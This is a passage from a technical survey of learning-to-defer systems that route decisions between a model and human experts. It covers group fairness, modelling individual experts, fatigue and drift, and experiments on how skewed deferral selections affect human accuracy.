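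Madras and colleagues also measured minimum subgroup accuracy with the inconsistent decision-maker, using four subgroups in each dataset, defined by race and age in COMPAS and by age and sex in Heritage Health. At any given minimum, the deferring systems had higher overall accuracy than those with the reject option. The same reviewer pointed out that this could make them less fair. If two systems are both 70% accurate on their worst subgroup, the one with the higher overall accuracy must be more accurate on the others, so its errors are less evenly spread. But the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest minimum, so their extra accuracy did not come with lower accuracy for the worst-served subgroup, even if the gaps between subgroups grew.

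### The same gap with different consequences

The size of the accuracy gap between groups isn't enough to judge a system. Suppose, for example, that the model is 80% accurate for each of two equally large groups, and the person is 90% accurate for the first and 70% for the second.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
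| Person decides a random half of each group | 85% | 75% | 80% | 10 points |
| Person decides the whole first group only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 points |

The random and selective policies defer to the person equally often and produce the same accuracy gap between the groups. Compared with the model alone, the random policy lowers the second group's accuracy by five points, while the selective policy raises the first group's by ten and leaves the second's unchanged. Minimum subgroup accuracy is 75% under the random policy and 80% under both the selective policy and the model alone, so it reflects the second group's loss but not the first group's gain.

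A constraint that requires equal error rates would rule out both. Each percentage point of the first group's cases deferred to the person raises that group's accuracy by 0.1 points, while each percentage point of the second group's cases lowers that group's accuracy by the same amount. If the system can't tell cases within a group apart, the accuracies are equal only when it never defers. The constraint then lowers the first group's accuracy by ten points without raising the second's.

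Better information about the person can change this. Suppose the system can identify a fifth of the second group's cases on which the person is 95% accurate and the model only 60%. Deferring those cases to the person raises the second group's accuracy to 87%. The system could then satisfy the constraint by deferring 70% of the first group's cases, which gives 87% for both groups. Without the constraint, it could reach 90% for the first group and 87% for the second. The constraint still lowers the first group's accuracy by three points, but both groups get more accurate decisions than they would from the model alone.

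### Who gets a human decision

Even a system that doesn't use group membership can send more of one group's cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that withhold a prediction from the decision-maker when its entropy is too high. Entropy measures uncertainty and, for a model with two labels, ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when it gives each label a probability of 50%. A limit of 0.72 withholds every prediction with a probability between 20% and 80%, the same range as in the earlier example of Chow's rule.

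The limit is the same for everyone, but models tend to be less certain about groups with little or poor data. In lending, members of those groups would wait for a manual review more often, and their results would depend more on which loan officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. They think showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer. But the warning could do harm too, for example if it encourages a biased officer to override an uncertain prediction that favours the applicant. Their case studies of credit and reoffending use hypothetical models, so they show how the harm could arise but not how often it does.

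A model can also be confidently wrong about a group, in which case too few of that group's cases reach a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those nobody has diagnosed or treated. If it clears them with high confidence, a rule that refers only uncertain cases never sends them to a radiologist.

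Jones and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five sets of images and text. As coverage (the share of cases the model answered) fell, average accuracy on the answered cases rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell, because the model's more confident answers about that group were more likely to be wrong. With models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, raising the threshold improved accuracy for every group.

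Uncertainty thresholds do not depend on who receives the deferred cases, and neither do some fairness measures. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) used deferral on COMPAS so that "high risk" labels were correct equally often for black and white defendants, as were "low risk" labels. The system deferred fewer than 20% of cases, but its thresholds were much stricter for black defendants. The equality covered only the cases the algorithm decided, so a biased judge could undo it when deciding the rest. Some recent methods leave fairness to the user. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes no fairness constraint and warns that the pattern of deferrals in lending could reveal applicants' demographic details.

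### Choosing among several biased people

With several decision-makers, a system can avoid one person's bias by asking someone else. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a classifier together with a function that assigns weights to the classifier and each expert for every case, and a weighted vote gives the answer. They also trained two fairer versions. The balanced version counts each group equally in the loss, however many cases it has. The minimax version minimises the loss for whichever group has the highest loss.

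The test used about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them offensive. Of the 20 simulated moderators, 15 were less accurate on posts in African-American English and five were less accurate on other posts. Each moderator's accuracy on the type of post they handled better was a random number between 60% and 100%. Their accuracy on the other type was a random number between 60% and that figure.

Keswani and colleagues then paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 of the posts, with about ten workers per post. In each pair of figures in the table, the second is accuracy on posts in African-American English and the first is accuracy on other posts.

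| | Simulated moderators | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86%, 96% | 76%, 80% |
| Joint training | 89%, 97% | 87%, 83% |
| Balanced version | 92%, 98% | 87%, 81% |
| Minimax version | 98%, 97% | 87%, 83% |

In the simulation, the minimax version nearly eliminated the gap and made the fewest errors. An existing method came close, at 97% and 95%, but it sent every post to the few most accurate moderators. The simulated results don't reliably show which dialect fared worse, because the paper's discussion gives the classifier's accuracy as 84% on African-American English and 91% on other posts, while its table shows higher accuracy on African-American English.

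With real people, deferral improved accuracy on both dialects, but the fairer versions brought no further improvement. A simple majority vote among the workers was right about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the trained system. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system needed more decisions from each worker.

There may also have been little bias to correct. Workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the 170 workers, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by an average of 7.1 points, and 92 were more accurate on other posts, by an average of 8.5 points. But each worker labelled only about 87 posts, roughly half of them in African-American English. With so few posts, someone who was 77% accurate on both kinds would show a gap of about seven points on average by chance. Most of the measured differences could therefore be noise, whereas the simulated moderators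 had real differences built in.

### When individual models help

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a harder simulation, in which 50 fraud analysts review applications to open bank accounts. An analyst's chance of error depends on many details of the application and sometimes on the model's score. Some analysts are especially likely to reject honest applicants aged 50 or over. The training data contain only one analyst's decision per application, and each analyst can review only a limited number of applications in each batch.

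Alves and colleagues compared two ways of assigning the cases to analysts. The first is random. The second predicts each analyst's errors and chooses the assignment with the lowest predicted loss for the whole batch. The loss weights a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongly rejected applicant. The fairness ratio is the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal. The table shows results when analysts could review up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications.

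| Team | Loss, random | Loss, individual models | Fairness ratio, random | Fairness ratio, individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types of analyst | 750 | 768 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Standard analysts | 731 | 777 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Analysts who use few details | 764 | 737 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Analysts who follow the model | 814 | 784 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Analysts unfair to older applicants | 712 | 682 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

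The model alone had a loss of 918 and a fairness ratio of 0.33. Individual models reduced the loss only for the teams whose behaviour was simple. For the mixed team and the standard analysts, random assignment gave a lower loss, possibly because the training data contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Individual models did make the mixed team fairer, because they had learned that analysts wrongly rejected older applicants more often.

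The unfair team had the lowest loss, so a bank that judged its analysts only by this loss would prefer that team. With random assignment, however, the team wrongly rejected people in one age group about five times as often as those in the other.

### When biased people also supply the labels

All these systems learned from correct labels. A company that automates a new task may have none, and may ask the employees who will handle deferred cases to label the training cases too. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) showed in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* how this can preserve the employees' biases.

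Suppose three-quarters of the employees are always right about group A and guess about group B, while the rest are always right about group B and guess about group A. If the system starts by choosing one employee at random for each case, its labels are right for 87.5% of group A and 62.5% of group B. Training then gives more weight to employees who agree with the labels and less to those who disagree, even when the label is wrong. Keswani and colleagues prove that repeating this process doesn't reduce the 25-point gap.

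Their remedy starts with some outside evidence about who is likely to be right. A company could ask moderators which dialects they use, or check everyone's answers on a small set of posts that it has labelled carefully. One of their algorithms uses this evidence to set the starting weights and then trains as usual. The other mixes the evidence with the learned weights and gradually reduces the evidence's influence. The weight of an accurate person whom the evidence overlooks can still grow if accurate people together hold more than half of the starting weight and that person is likely enough to be consulted.

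In a test with two simulated experts, each was always right on one cluster of cases and right only 20% of the time on the other. Without outside evidence, the system was about 60% accurate. With weak evidence, which gave the right expert 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the first algorithm reached 92%. The second never exceeded about 75% because it changed the weights too slowly.

The gains were smaller with 40 simulated moderators, 30 of whom were 30 points less accurate on African-American English. The paper reports that choosing moderators at random gave accuracies of 66% on standard English and 87% on African-American English. When the evidence identified two suitable moderators for each dialect, the first algorithm reached 72% and 88%. Identifying more suitable moderators narrowed the gap between dialects further. The dialect labels may be reversed, since most of the moderators were designed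 to be less accurate on African-American English.

### Fairness and workload in medical imaging

A hospital also needs to know how much of its clinicians' time a fairer system would take. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) introduced FairHAI, a benchmark that measures accuracy and fairness at every level of coverage, using four public collections of skin images, mammograms and chest X-rays. The accuracy score is the AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A second score lowers the AUC when the AUC differs between groups. The benchmark averages each score over all levels of coverage to give a single figure for each.

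Zhang and colleagues also built PecMan, a system with a separate model for each group. A gating network determines which of the models to use and whether to consult the clinician, and another network combines their answers. The system needs patients' group labels only during training. On skin images at 50% coverage, about 30% of the cases sent to a model went to the one for the other sex. This did little harm because each model also worked adequately on the other group.

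PecMan had the highest scores on all four collections. On mammograms, its fairness-adjusted score was 89.7, compared with 88.6 for the two closest methods, one of which was a version of the fair deferral system of Madras and colleagues. On every collection, that version also beat a newer deferral method that had no fairness penalty. The two methods also differed in design, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

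The averaged scores weight every workload equally, but a hospital with enough staff to read 10% of its scans would need the results at 90% coverage. The benchmark also tests biased models much more than biased clinicians. In three of the four collections, the simulated clinician is equally accurate for both groups, at 95% or 98%. Accuracy differs only on mammograms, where it is 92% for patients aged 55 or under and 98% for older ones. Even on mammograms, errors are random within each group, so no scan is harder for the clinician than another in the same group.

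### Random errors and shared prejudice

A method that can't find a simple bias in plentiful simulated data is unlikely to find a subtler one in a hospital's records. Success on simulated data is less informative than failure, partly because simulated people usually make their mistakes independently.

Suppose 40 moderators judge posts in a dialect that only 10 of them understand. Those 10 are always right, and the other 30 are right half the time. If the 30 guess independently, a majority vote is right about 96% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out. If a shared misunderstanding makes all 30 wrong on the same half of the posts, the vote is right only 50% of the time, even though each moderator is as accurate as before. A simulation that specifies only accuracies and draws errors independently would therefore overstate how well voting corrects for shared prejudice.

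The choice of simulator can distort the results in other ways. Alves and colleagues criticise training a second classifier to act as the person. It learns in the same way as the model and from mostly the same features, so the two may agree more than a model and a person would. They also warn that their own simulated analysts may exaggerate bias. Each analyst's chance of error rises or falls steadily with every feature, so a feature correlated with age can add to the unfairness.

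Using people's predictions avoids some of these problems. Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on COMPAS with people's predictions for 1,000 defendants. Unlike the decision-maker of Madras and colleagues, these people had to predict reoffending from a description of the defendant. Charusaie and Samadi had no human predictions for their income data, so they simulated an expert who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else.

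Pesenti and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when people received a skewed selection of cases. They also found that standard deferral methods do select some classes more than others, and may send people a disproportionate share of the rare ones. Answers collected in advance cannot reproduce this drop in accuracy, and neither can simulated answers with fixed error rates.

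## Models of particular people, their workload and their changes over time

Two radiologists can be equally accurate and still make opposite mistakes. Suppose Dr Evans and Dr Flores read the same 1,000 scans, 200 of which show cancer.

| | Scans with cancer | Clear scans |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Evans answers "cancer" | 160 (80%) | 80 (10%) |
| Dr Evans answers "clear" | 40 (20%) | 720 (90%) |
| Dr Flores answers "cancer" | 120 (60%) | 40 (5%) |
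| Dr Flores answers "clear" | 80 (40%) | 760 (95%) |

Both doctors classify 880 scans correctly, or 88%, but Dr Flores misses twice as many cancers as the other doctor and raises half as many false alarms. Each doctor's percentages form a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each correct label. A hospital that knows the correct labels can estimate the matrix by counting. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate it without the correct labels, from the pattern of agreement between several people.

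### Combining a person's answer with the model's probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use the matrix to merge a person's label with a model's probabilities. For each possible label, they multiply two numbers:

(chance that the person gives this answer when the label is correct) × (model's probability for the label)

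Dividing the products by their total makes them sum to 1. Suppose the model puts the probability of cancer at 30%. If Dr Evans answers "cancer", the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for cancer and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for clear, so the merged probability of cancer is 0.24/0.31, or 77%. If she answers "clear", it is 9%. The same answers from Dr Flores give 84% and 15%, so a "clear" from her lowers the probability of cancer by less.

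Dr Evans's answer of "cancer" multiplies the odds of cancer by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and her answer of "clear" divides them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). The merged answer therefore differs from her "cancer" only when the model's probability of cancer is below 11%, and from her "clear" only when it is above 82%. Between those limits, the merged answer is always the same as hers. A rejector given her confusion matrix would defer to her in exactly the same range. At 30%, for example, she is right with probability 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 90% = 87%, and the model is right with probability 70%. With two labels, deferral gives the same answers as combining for less work, since she doesn't have to read the scans outside the range. With three or more, combining can do better, because it can pick a label that neither she nor the model would have chosen alone.

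Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which crowd workers sorted 10,000 small pictures into ten classes, and on distorted photographs in sixteen classes.

| | Model's error rate | People's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| Distorted photographs | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

These gains depended on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Making a model overconfident without changing its answers moved the combined error rate towards the model's own, while making it underconfident moved the rate towards the person's.

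As few as ten checked images were enough to fit the combination. A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 free entries, so ten images alone can't determine it. The method starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training images and that the person's mistakes are spread evenly, then adjusts this as checked answers arrive. A starting assumption also helps avoid reading too much into a short history. If it counts as 60 scans at 90% accuracy, a doctor who gets 14 of her first 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 68/80, or 85%, instead of 70%.

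With ten images, the system relies mostly on a description of people in general. The tests also didn't involve any particular person, because the "human" answer to each image was picked at random from labels given by many workers.

The formula assumes that, for a given correct label, the person's answer is unrelated to the model's probabilities. If the same faint tumours mislead both, the system counts one piece of evidence twice. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind in their two datasets.

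They also extended Dawid and Skene's approach to a person and a model whose answers nobody has checked. The program starts with a rough matrix, computes the probability of each label for every case, and then re-estimates the matrix using those probabilities as fractional counts. A scan with a 77% probability of cancer that Dr Evans called "cancer" counts as 0.77 of a detected cancer and 0.23 of a false alarm. The program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. This version needed more human labels, but it too could outperform both the person and the model. Because it relies on agreement instead of known correct answers, it treats a mistake that the person and the model share as correct.

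### Several colleagues, and a newcomer

A system that can defer to several specific people usually has a separate deferral output for each and picks the highest-scoring option, so a hospital would have to retrain it whenever somebody joined or left. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single deferral output whose inputs are the case and a description of whoever is on duty. The best rule still compares the person's accuracy with the model's, but the result now depends on who is on duty.

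The description of a person can be a list of facts, such as years in practice, certificates and the quality of past diagnoses. A more general option is a context set, which contains a few cases with the person's answers and the correct labels. Tailor and colleagues tried two ways of using it. One starts with a model of a typical expert and fine-tunes it on the context set. The other trains a second network to summarise the set as a list of numbers, which the rejector takes as input. A refinement gives more weight to the cases in the set that most resemble the current one.

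A few answers can be informative because people's strengths follow patterns. Suppose a region's radiologists are divided equally between the two types in the earlier example. Nodule specialists are right about 98% of small nodules and 82% of old scars, and scar specialists have the reverse accuracies. The model is 92% accurate on both, so the system should give it every scan while a newcomer's type is unknown. If she then misreads two of ten checked nodules, she is about nineteen times as likely to be a scar specialist as a nodule specialist. Her expected accuracy on scars rises to 97%, and the system should send them to her even though it has no record of her reading one.

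This inference would fail for a radiologist who is bad at both. Tailor and colleagues prove that their losses are consistent, assuming that newcomers come from the same population as the people in the training data and that this population doesn't change. In tests on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, the method still worked well as the experts became more varied.

Deferral systems can learn from data in which different people answered different cases, which makes collection easier. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, further reduce the number of answers needed from each expert. They learn a numerical profile of each expert from a few answers, use it to generate the answers that the expert would probably have given to other cases, and train the deferral system on those. On three datasets, the resulting system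 quickly approached what they call oracle-level performance. The generated answers can only extend patterns in the few real ones, so a weakness that never appeared in the real answers would also be missing from the training data.

### Decisions that nobody recorded

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why workplaces rarely have the complete records of people's decisions that standard learning to defer needs. In its example, an online shop's model screens thousands of purchases a day, and fraud analysts review perhaps the most difficult 5%. The shop has no record of what the analysts would have decided about the other 95%. Modelling each analyst separately is harder still, because if all ten members of a team reviewed every deferred purchase, the team could handle only a tenth as many.

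Mozannar and Sontag suggested using the cases a person has decided to train a model that predicts their decisions on the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the two groups of cases differ, as they will if the existing system defers cases when its confidence is low. If an analyst is right about 75% of the purchases deferred to her, her records don't show whether she would be right about 80% or 99% of the others. A company that already defers by confidence therefore can't use its own records to switch to learning to defer. After switching, a company can't retrain on its new records either, because the rejector determined which decisions they contain.

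The correct label may also be missing. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so the records can show her missed frauds but not her false alarms.

Leitão and colleagues also criticise joint training, because a classifier that has learned to ignore the deferred cases can't advise the analysts on them or take over if the analysts are away. They recommend training the classifier first and then learning only how to assign cases. Their last practical objection is about capacity. Suppose Ana gets 99% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones right, Ben gets 97% and 70% right, and each can review 100 cases. A rule that picks the best person for each case sends everything to Ana. With 100 cases of each kind, the best feasible plan gives her the hard ones and Ben the easy ones, for 187 correct decisions, compared with 169 the other way round.

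*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* removes the need for complete records by learning during use. In each round, the algorithm receives a case and a list of the available people. It usually chooses the option with the highest score, but with a small probability γ it chooses at random among all the labels and available people. It then receives feedback only on whether the chosen option was right. To compensate for choosing some options rarely, it divides each result by the probability of having chosen that option.

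Under some technical assumptions, the algorithm's average excess loss per case, compared with the best fixed linear rule, falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of cases. Halving the guaranteed limit on this loss therefore takes eight times as many cases. With two labels, three doctors and γ at 10%, the system would pick a diagnosis at random for 4% of patients, and half of those diagnoses would be wrong. A hospital could have the system choose randomly only among the doctors, but the published guarantee covers random choices among all the options.

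### People who answer strategically

Even complete records can mislead if people choose their answers to influence the system. Katt and Kaski's main objection to treating people as oracles is that people form a picture of how a system learns and adjust their answers to steer it (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a thermostat estimates that its owner likes 18 degrees, when she likes 21. She thinks it averages her answers with its current estimate, so she says 24. If she is right, its new estimate is 21. If it instead adopts her latest answer, the room will be three degrees too warm.

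Katt and Kaski describe such a user with three components: what the user really wants, what the user thinks the system believed at the start, and an objective that depends on the system's beliefs. The user considers how each possible answer would change those beliefs. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of the resulting utility, so better answers are more likely but mistakes remain possible. The system can then infer what the user wants from the answers. It can't treat them as independent measurements, because each answer depends on the questions and answers before it.

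Katt and Kaski tried this with simulated users in two settings. In the first, the system asks the user to score one option at a time and searches for the user's favourite. Users who correctly understood the system got better results by steering it than by scoring truthfully, while users who misunderstood it could get poor results. In the second, the user chooses which items to label as liked or disliked, and the system learns to recommend others. Some strategies worked about as well as labelling at random. Labelling favourites together with items that the user only just dislikes, which Katt and Kaski consider a reasonable strategy for a person, made learning much slower.

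Both tests varied the user while the system used standard methods. They show that a wrong assumption about the user can harm performance, but not how much the richer model would improve a system. That model must also correctly represent what the user thinks of the system, which is harder to observe than accuracy.

### Accuracy that depends on workload

A person's accuracy can also change without any strategy, through practice or tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* introduces a system called FALCON, in which accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases the person has handled in the current session. During a warm-up phase, accuracy rises from a starting level to a peak:

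start + (peak − start) × (ρ / ρ₁)²

Here ρ₁ is the workload at which the peak occurs. After that, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ₂)))

The decline is halfway complete at ρ₂, and k sets how sudden it is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 cases, the peak comes after 10 cases. Accuracy is still 98% after 50 cases, but it falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

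The count of cases a person has handled rises only when they handle another, so each deferral affects later ones. Suppose a doctor is right about 95% of her first 50 scans and 75% of any after that. The model is right about 90% of the 50 morning scans and 60% of the 50 afternoon scans. A rule that compares current accuracies sends her all 100, and she gets 85 right on average. If the model reads the morning scans and she reads the afternoon ones, they get 92.5 right on average. As with a queue, a good deferral rule has to account for the effect of each case on later ones.

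FALCON learns to account for this by reinforcement learning, which means trying many sequences of decisions and favouring those that bring the most reward. The system's state consists of the current image and the workload so far, its two actions are to predict or defer, and its reward is 1 for each correct decision. The designers also set lower and upper limits on the person's share of the cases. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, they set the limits at 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty on deferral grows while the person's share is above the upper limit, and a penalty on keeping cases grows while it is below the lower one. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

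The tests used four image collections, in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. On Cifar100, the simulated people started at 70–90% accuracy, with a floor of 40–50%. The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Images | FALCON | Mozannar and Sontag's method | Method of Tailor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar100) | 74.0% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
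| Emotions in photographs (Flickr10K) | 64.4% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Bone tissue from mice (MiceBone) | 86.1% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 3.0 points on Cifar100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other datasets. In separate tests on Cifar100, with every method trained for the fatigue pattern being tested, its lead grew from 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate throughout to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When the person stayed accurate, sharing the work between the person and the model was no better than using the better of the two alone.

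The method of Tailor and colleagues did poorly because the simulated people differed in how fast they tired, not in which images they knew well. At a given workload, each person was equally likely to misclassify any image, so the method had no individual specialities to discover. The result is therefore little evidence of how useful the method would be in a hospital.

To check the results against real behaviour, the researchers used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive films. FALCON again did best, but the person was still simulated, because the researchers applied the curve to colon images and generated the mistakes at random.

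FALCON assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers until the session ends, and all of these results come from people who tire in that way. The paper acknowledges that difficult cases may tire people more and that individuals may follow other patterns. Training took ten million iterations, so a designer has to train such a policy on a simulator rather than on one doctor's decisions.

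### Accuracy that changes over time

Mou and colleagues' rule does not assume a particular curve. It compares the person's accuracy with the model's at each moment, so tracking the person helps only if they are more accurate than the model at some times of day and less accurate at others. In the study of 197 radiologists, specificity fell from about 83% to 72% during the morning. That fall would matter to a hospital whose model has a specificity of 77%, but a hospital whose model has a specificity of 90% would have no reason to track the time of day.

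The rejector has two versions. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each case's position in the session. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. At each step, it receives the features of the case and whether the person's last checked answer was right. When the model handles a case, the person gives no new answer, so the network keeps the previous result.

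Unlike in FALCON, the person's accuracy depends on how many cases have passed in the session, including those the model handled. If the model handles thirty cases in a row, FALCON's simulated person is as fresh as before, while this one has moved thirty steps along the accuracy curve. The curve can include recovery after lunch, but the system can't keep the person fresh by deferring fewer cases.

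Mou and colleagues looked for realistic curves among the 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers, each of whom labelled 200 images. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than ten percentage points between the first 100 images and the second, and nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops. But those nine are only about one in 290 of all the workers, and some of their drops could be due to chance. If all 2,571 workers had average accuracy that never changed, chance alone would produce one or two such drops, and more if some workers were less accurate.

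Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 and simulated people who followed their curves. The comparison is with a system that ignores time.

| Worker | System that ignores time | Recurrent network | Same network, no feedback on answers | Gain when replaying real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

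Worker 454, who produced the largest gain, failed four of ten attention checks and seems to have stopped paying attention partway through. The gain for worker 54 on real answers could be due to chance.

Withholding all feedback lost at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing when in the session the person usually declines. Feedback was more useful when the person behaved unexpectedly. During a temporary 15-point drop that had not occurred in training, feedback added 0.2 to 0.6 points.

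The replay of real answers can't show whether one day's accuracy curve predicts the next day's, because each worker answered 200 images in one session and Mou and colleagues used those same answers to draw the curve for training and to test the result. In a separate test, they extended the session ten steps beyond the training length. When the simulated version of worker 54 was ten points less accurate than expected in those extra steps, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. The simpler version stayed ahead in every such test.

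For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the curve from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each draft matched the version reviewed by a senior colleague. The match got worse during the day, improved around midday and recovered less towards the end of the week. They first scaled this pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, 69.5% to 88.5%, but found the changes too small to affect who should read a scan. They then amplified the swings until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this exaggerated drift, the recurrent network raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the general group of trainees and from 0.774 to 0.806 for those in the emergency department. Mou and colleagues describe the curves as a stress test, not an estimate of radiologists' performance.

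A third set of tests, on offensive Twitter posts, used invented accuracy curves. The recurrent network gained 1.3 or 1.4 points when the simulated moderator tired and 0.9 points when the moderator improved with practice.

### The price of knowing someone well

These simulations mostly produced gains of one to five points, often with larger swings in accuracy than a hospital would expect. Showing that a particular doctor changes takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her specificity from 83% to 72%, a hospital would need about 220 checked scans of healthy patients from each part of her morning. Confirming that a patient was healthy may take months or years, and the doctor's habits could change by then.

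A short recent record is quicker to collect but easy to misread. Someone who is steadily right 80% of the time will get six or fewer answers right in about one of every eight sets of ten. A system that reacted strongly to her last ten answers would often take scans away from her even though her accuracy hadn't changed. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback, so that the system can correct such mistakes.

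A hospital could reduce overfitting by starting from the average for all its doctors and moving towards an individual estimate only as more of a doctor's decisions are checked, as Kerrigan and colleagues do with confusion matrices. The system would then take longer to recognise an unusual doctor's strengths. For most doctors, a shared timetable of when accuracy tends to fall might provide much of the benefit without a personal record, although neither drift paper compared the two.

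Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use a record of someone's mistakes to monitor them, and they want the record used only for decisions about deferral. They also want people to be able to override the model, because the system takes over more of a person's cases when it classifies them as tired. The privacy problem would grow if designers added physical signs of fatigue, which both papers on drift mention as a possible input. Doctors who know that their recent answers determine their workload might also start to answer strategically, which neither drift model accounts for.

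## Experiments with people who receive deferred cases or advice

Most simulations of deferral fix a person's accuracy on each case in advance, then let the rejector choose which cases the person decides. This assumes that people's answers don't depend on which other cases the rejector sends them or what they know about the rejector. Experiments can test that assumption by giving people similar cases under different arrangements.

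### A selection dominated by one class

Pesenti and colleagues first examined which cases three deferral methods select. One method defers when the classifier's confidence is low, another compares that confidence with the predicted chance that a person is right, and the third trains the classifier and rejector together. In their chest X-ray data, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, where about 10% of all images were deferred, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing a collapsed lung.

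For three other data sets, the researchers removed training images of one class and left the test images unchanged. A classifier tends to be less confident about a class with few training images, so all three methods deferred more images of that class.

| Data set | Class's share of deferred cases, original training data | Class's share after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 46–53% | 67–91% |
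| Hate speech | 47–50% | 90–93% |
| Everyday objects | 6–7% | 27–33% |

When a class is rare in training but common in use, as in the altered data sets, deferring it too often makes the selection of deferred cases lopsided. If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test X-rays as in the training images, they would make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred images. The radiologist would still see a more even mix than in the full set, where 97% of images show no collapsed lung.

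To see how a lopsided selection affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, all of which the joint training method had deferred. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a selection that was 90%, 50% or 10% smooth, and drew every selection from the same two pools. Participants saw twelve examples and practised on four images, but never received feedback.

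| Selection | Participants | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 72 | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 73 | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 81 | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. In both skewed groups, people were less accurate on the class that dominated their selection. The selection had no significant main effect on accuracy, but it interacted significantly with the class of image. These results are compatible because accuracy was similar across the groups when the two classes were weighted equally (74%, 75% and 72%). People in the skewed groups could still tell the classes apart about as well as before, but most of their images now came from the class on which they had become less accurate.

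This result contradicts the assumption that a person is a fixed predictor. A designer using the balanced group's accuracies would expect overall accuracy of 73% in the mostly smooth group and 77% in the mostly non-smooth group, but the actual figures were 65% and 66%. If a model classified 70% of these images correctly, the standard rule would send them to people who are less accurate than the model.

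Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit, like students who doubt their answers when an exam seems to have too many Bs in a row. The accuracies are consistent with this, since both unbalanced groups' answers were closer to an even split than they would have been with the balanced group's accuracies. The mostly smooth group called about 57% of their images smooth, rather than 67%, and the mostly non-smooth group called 39% smooth, rather than 27%.

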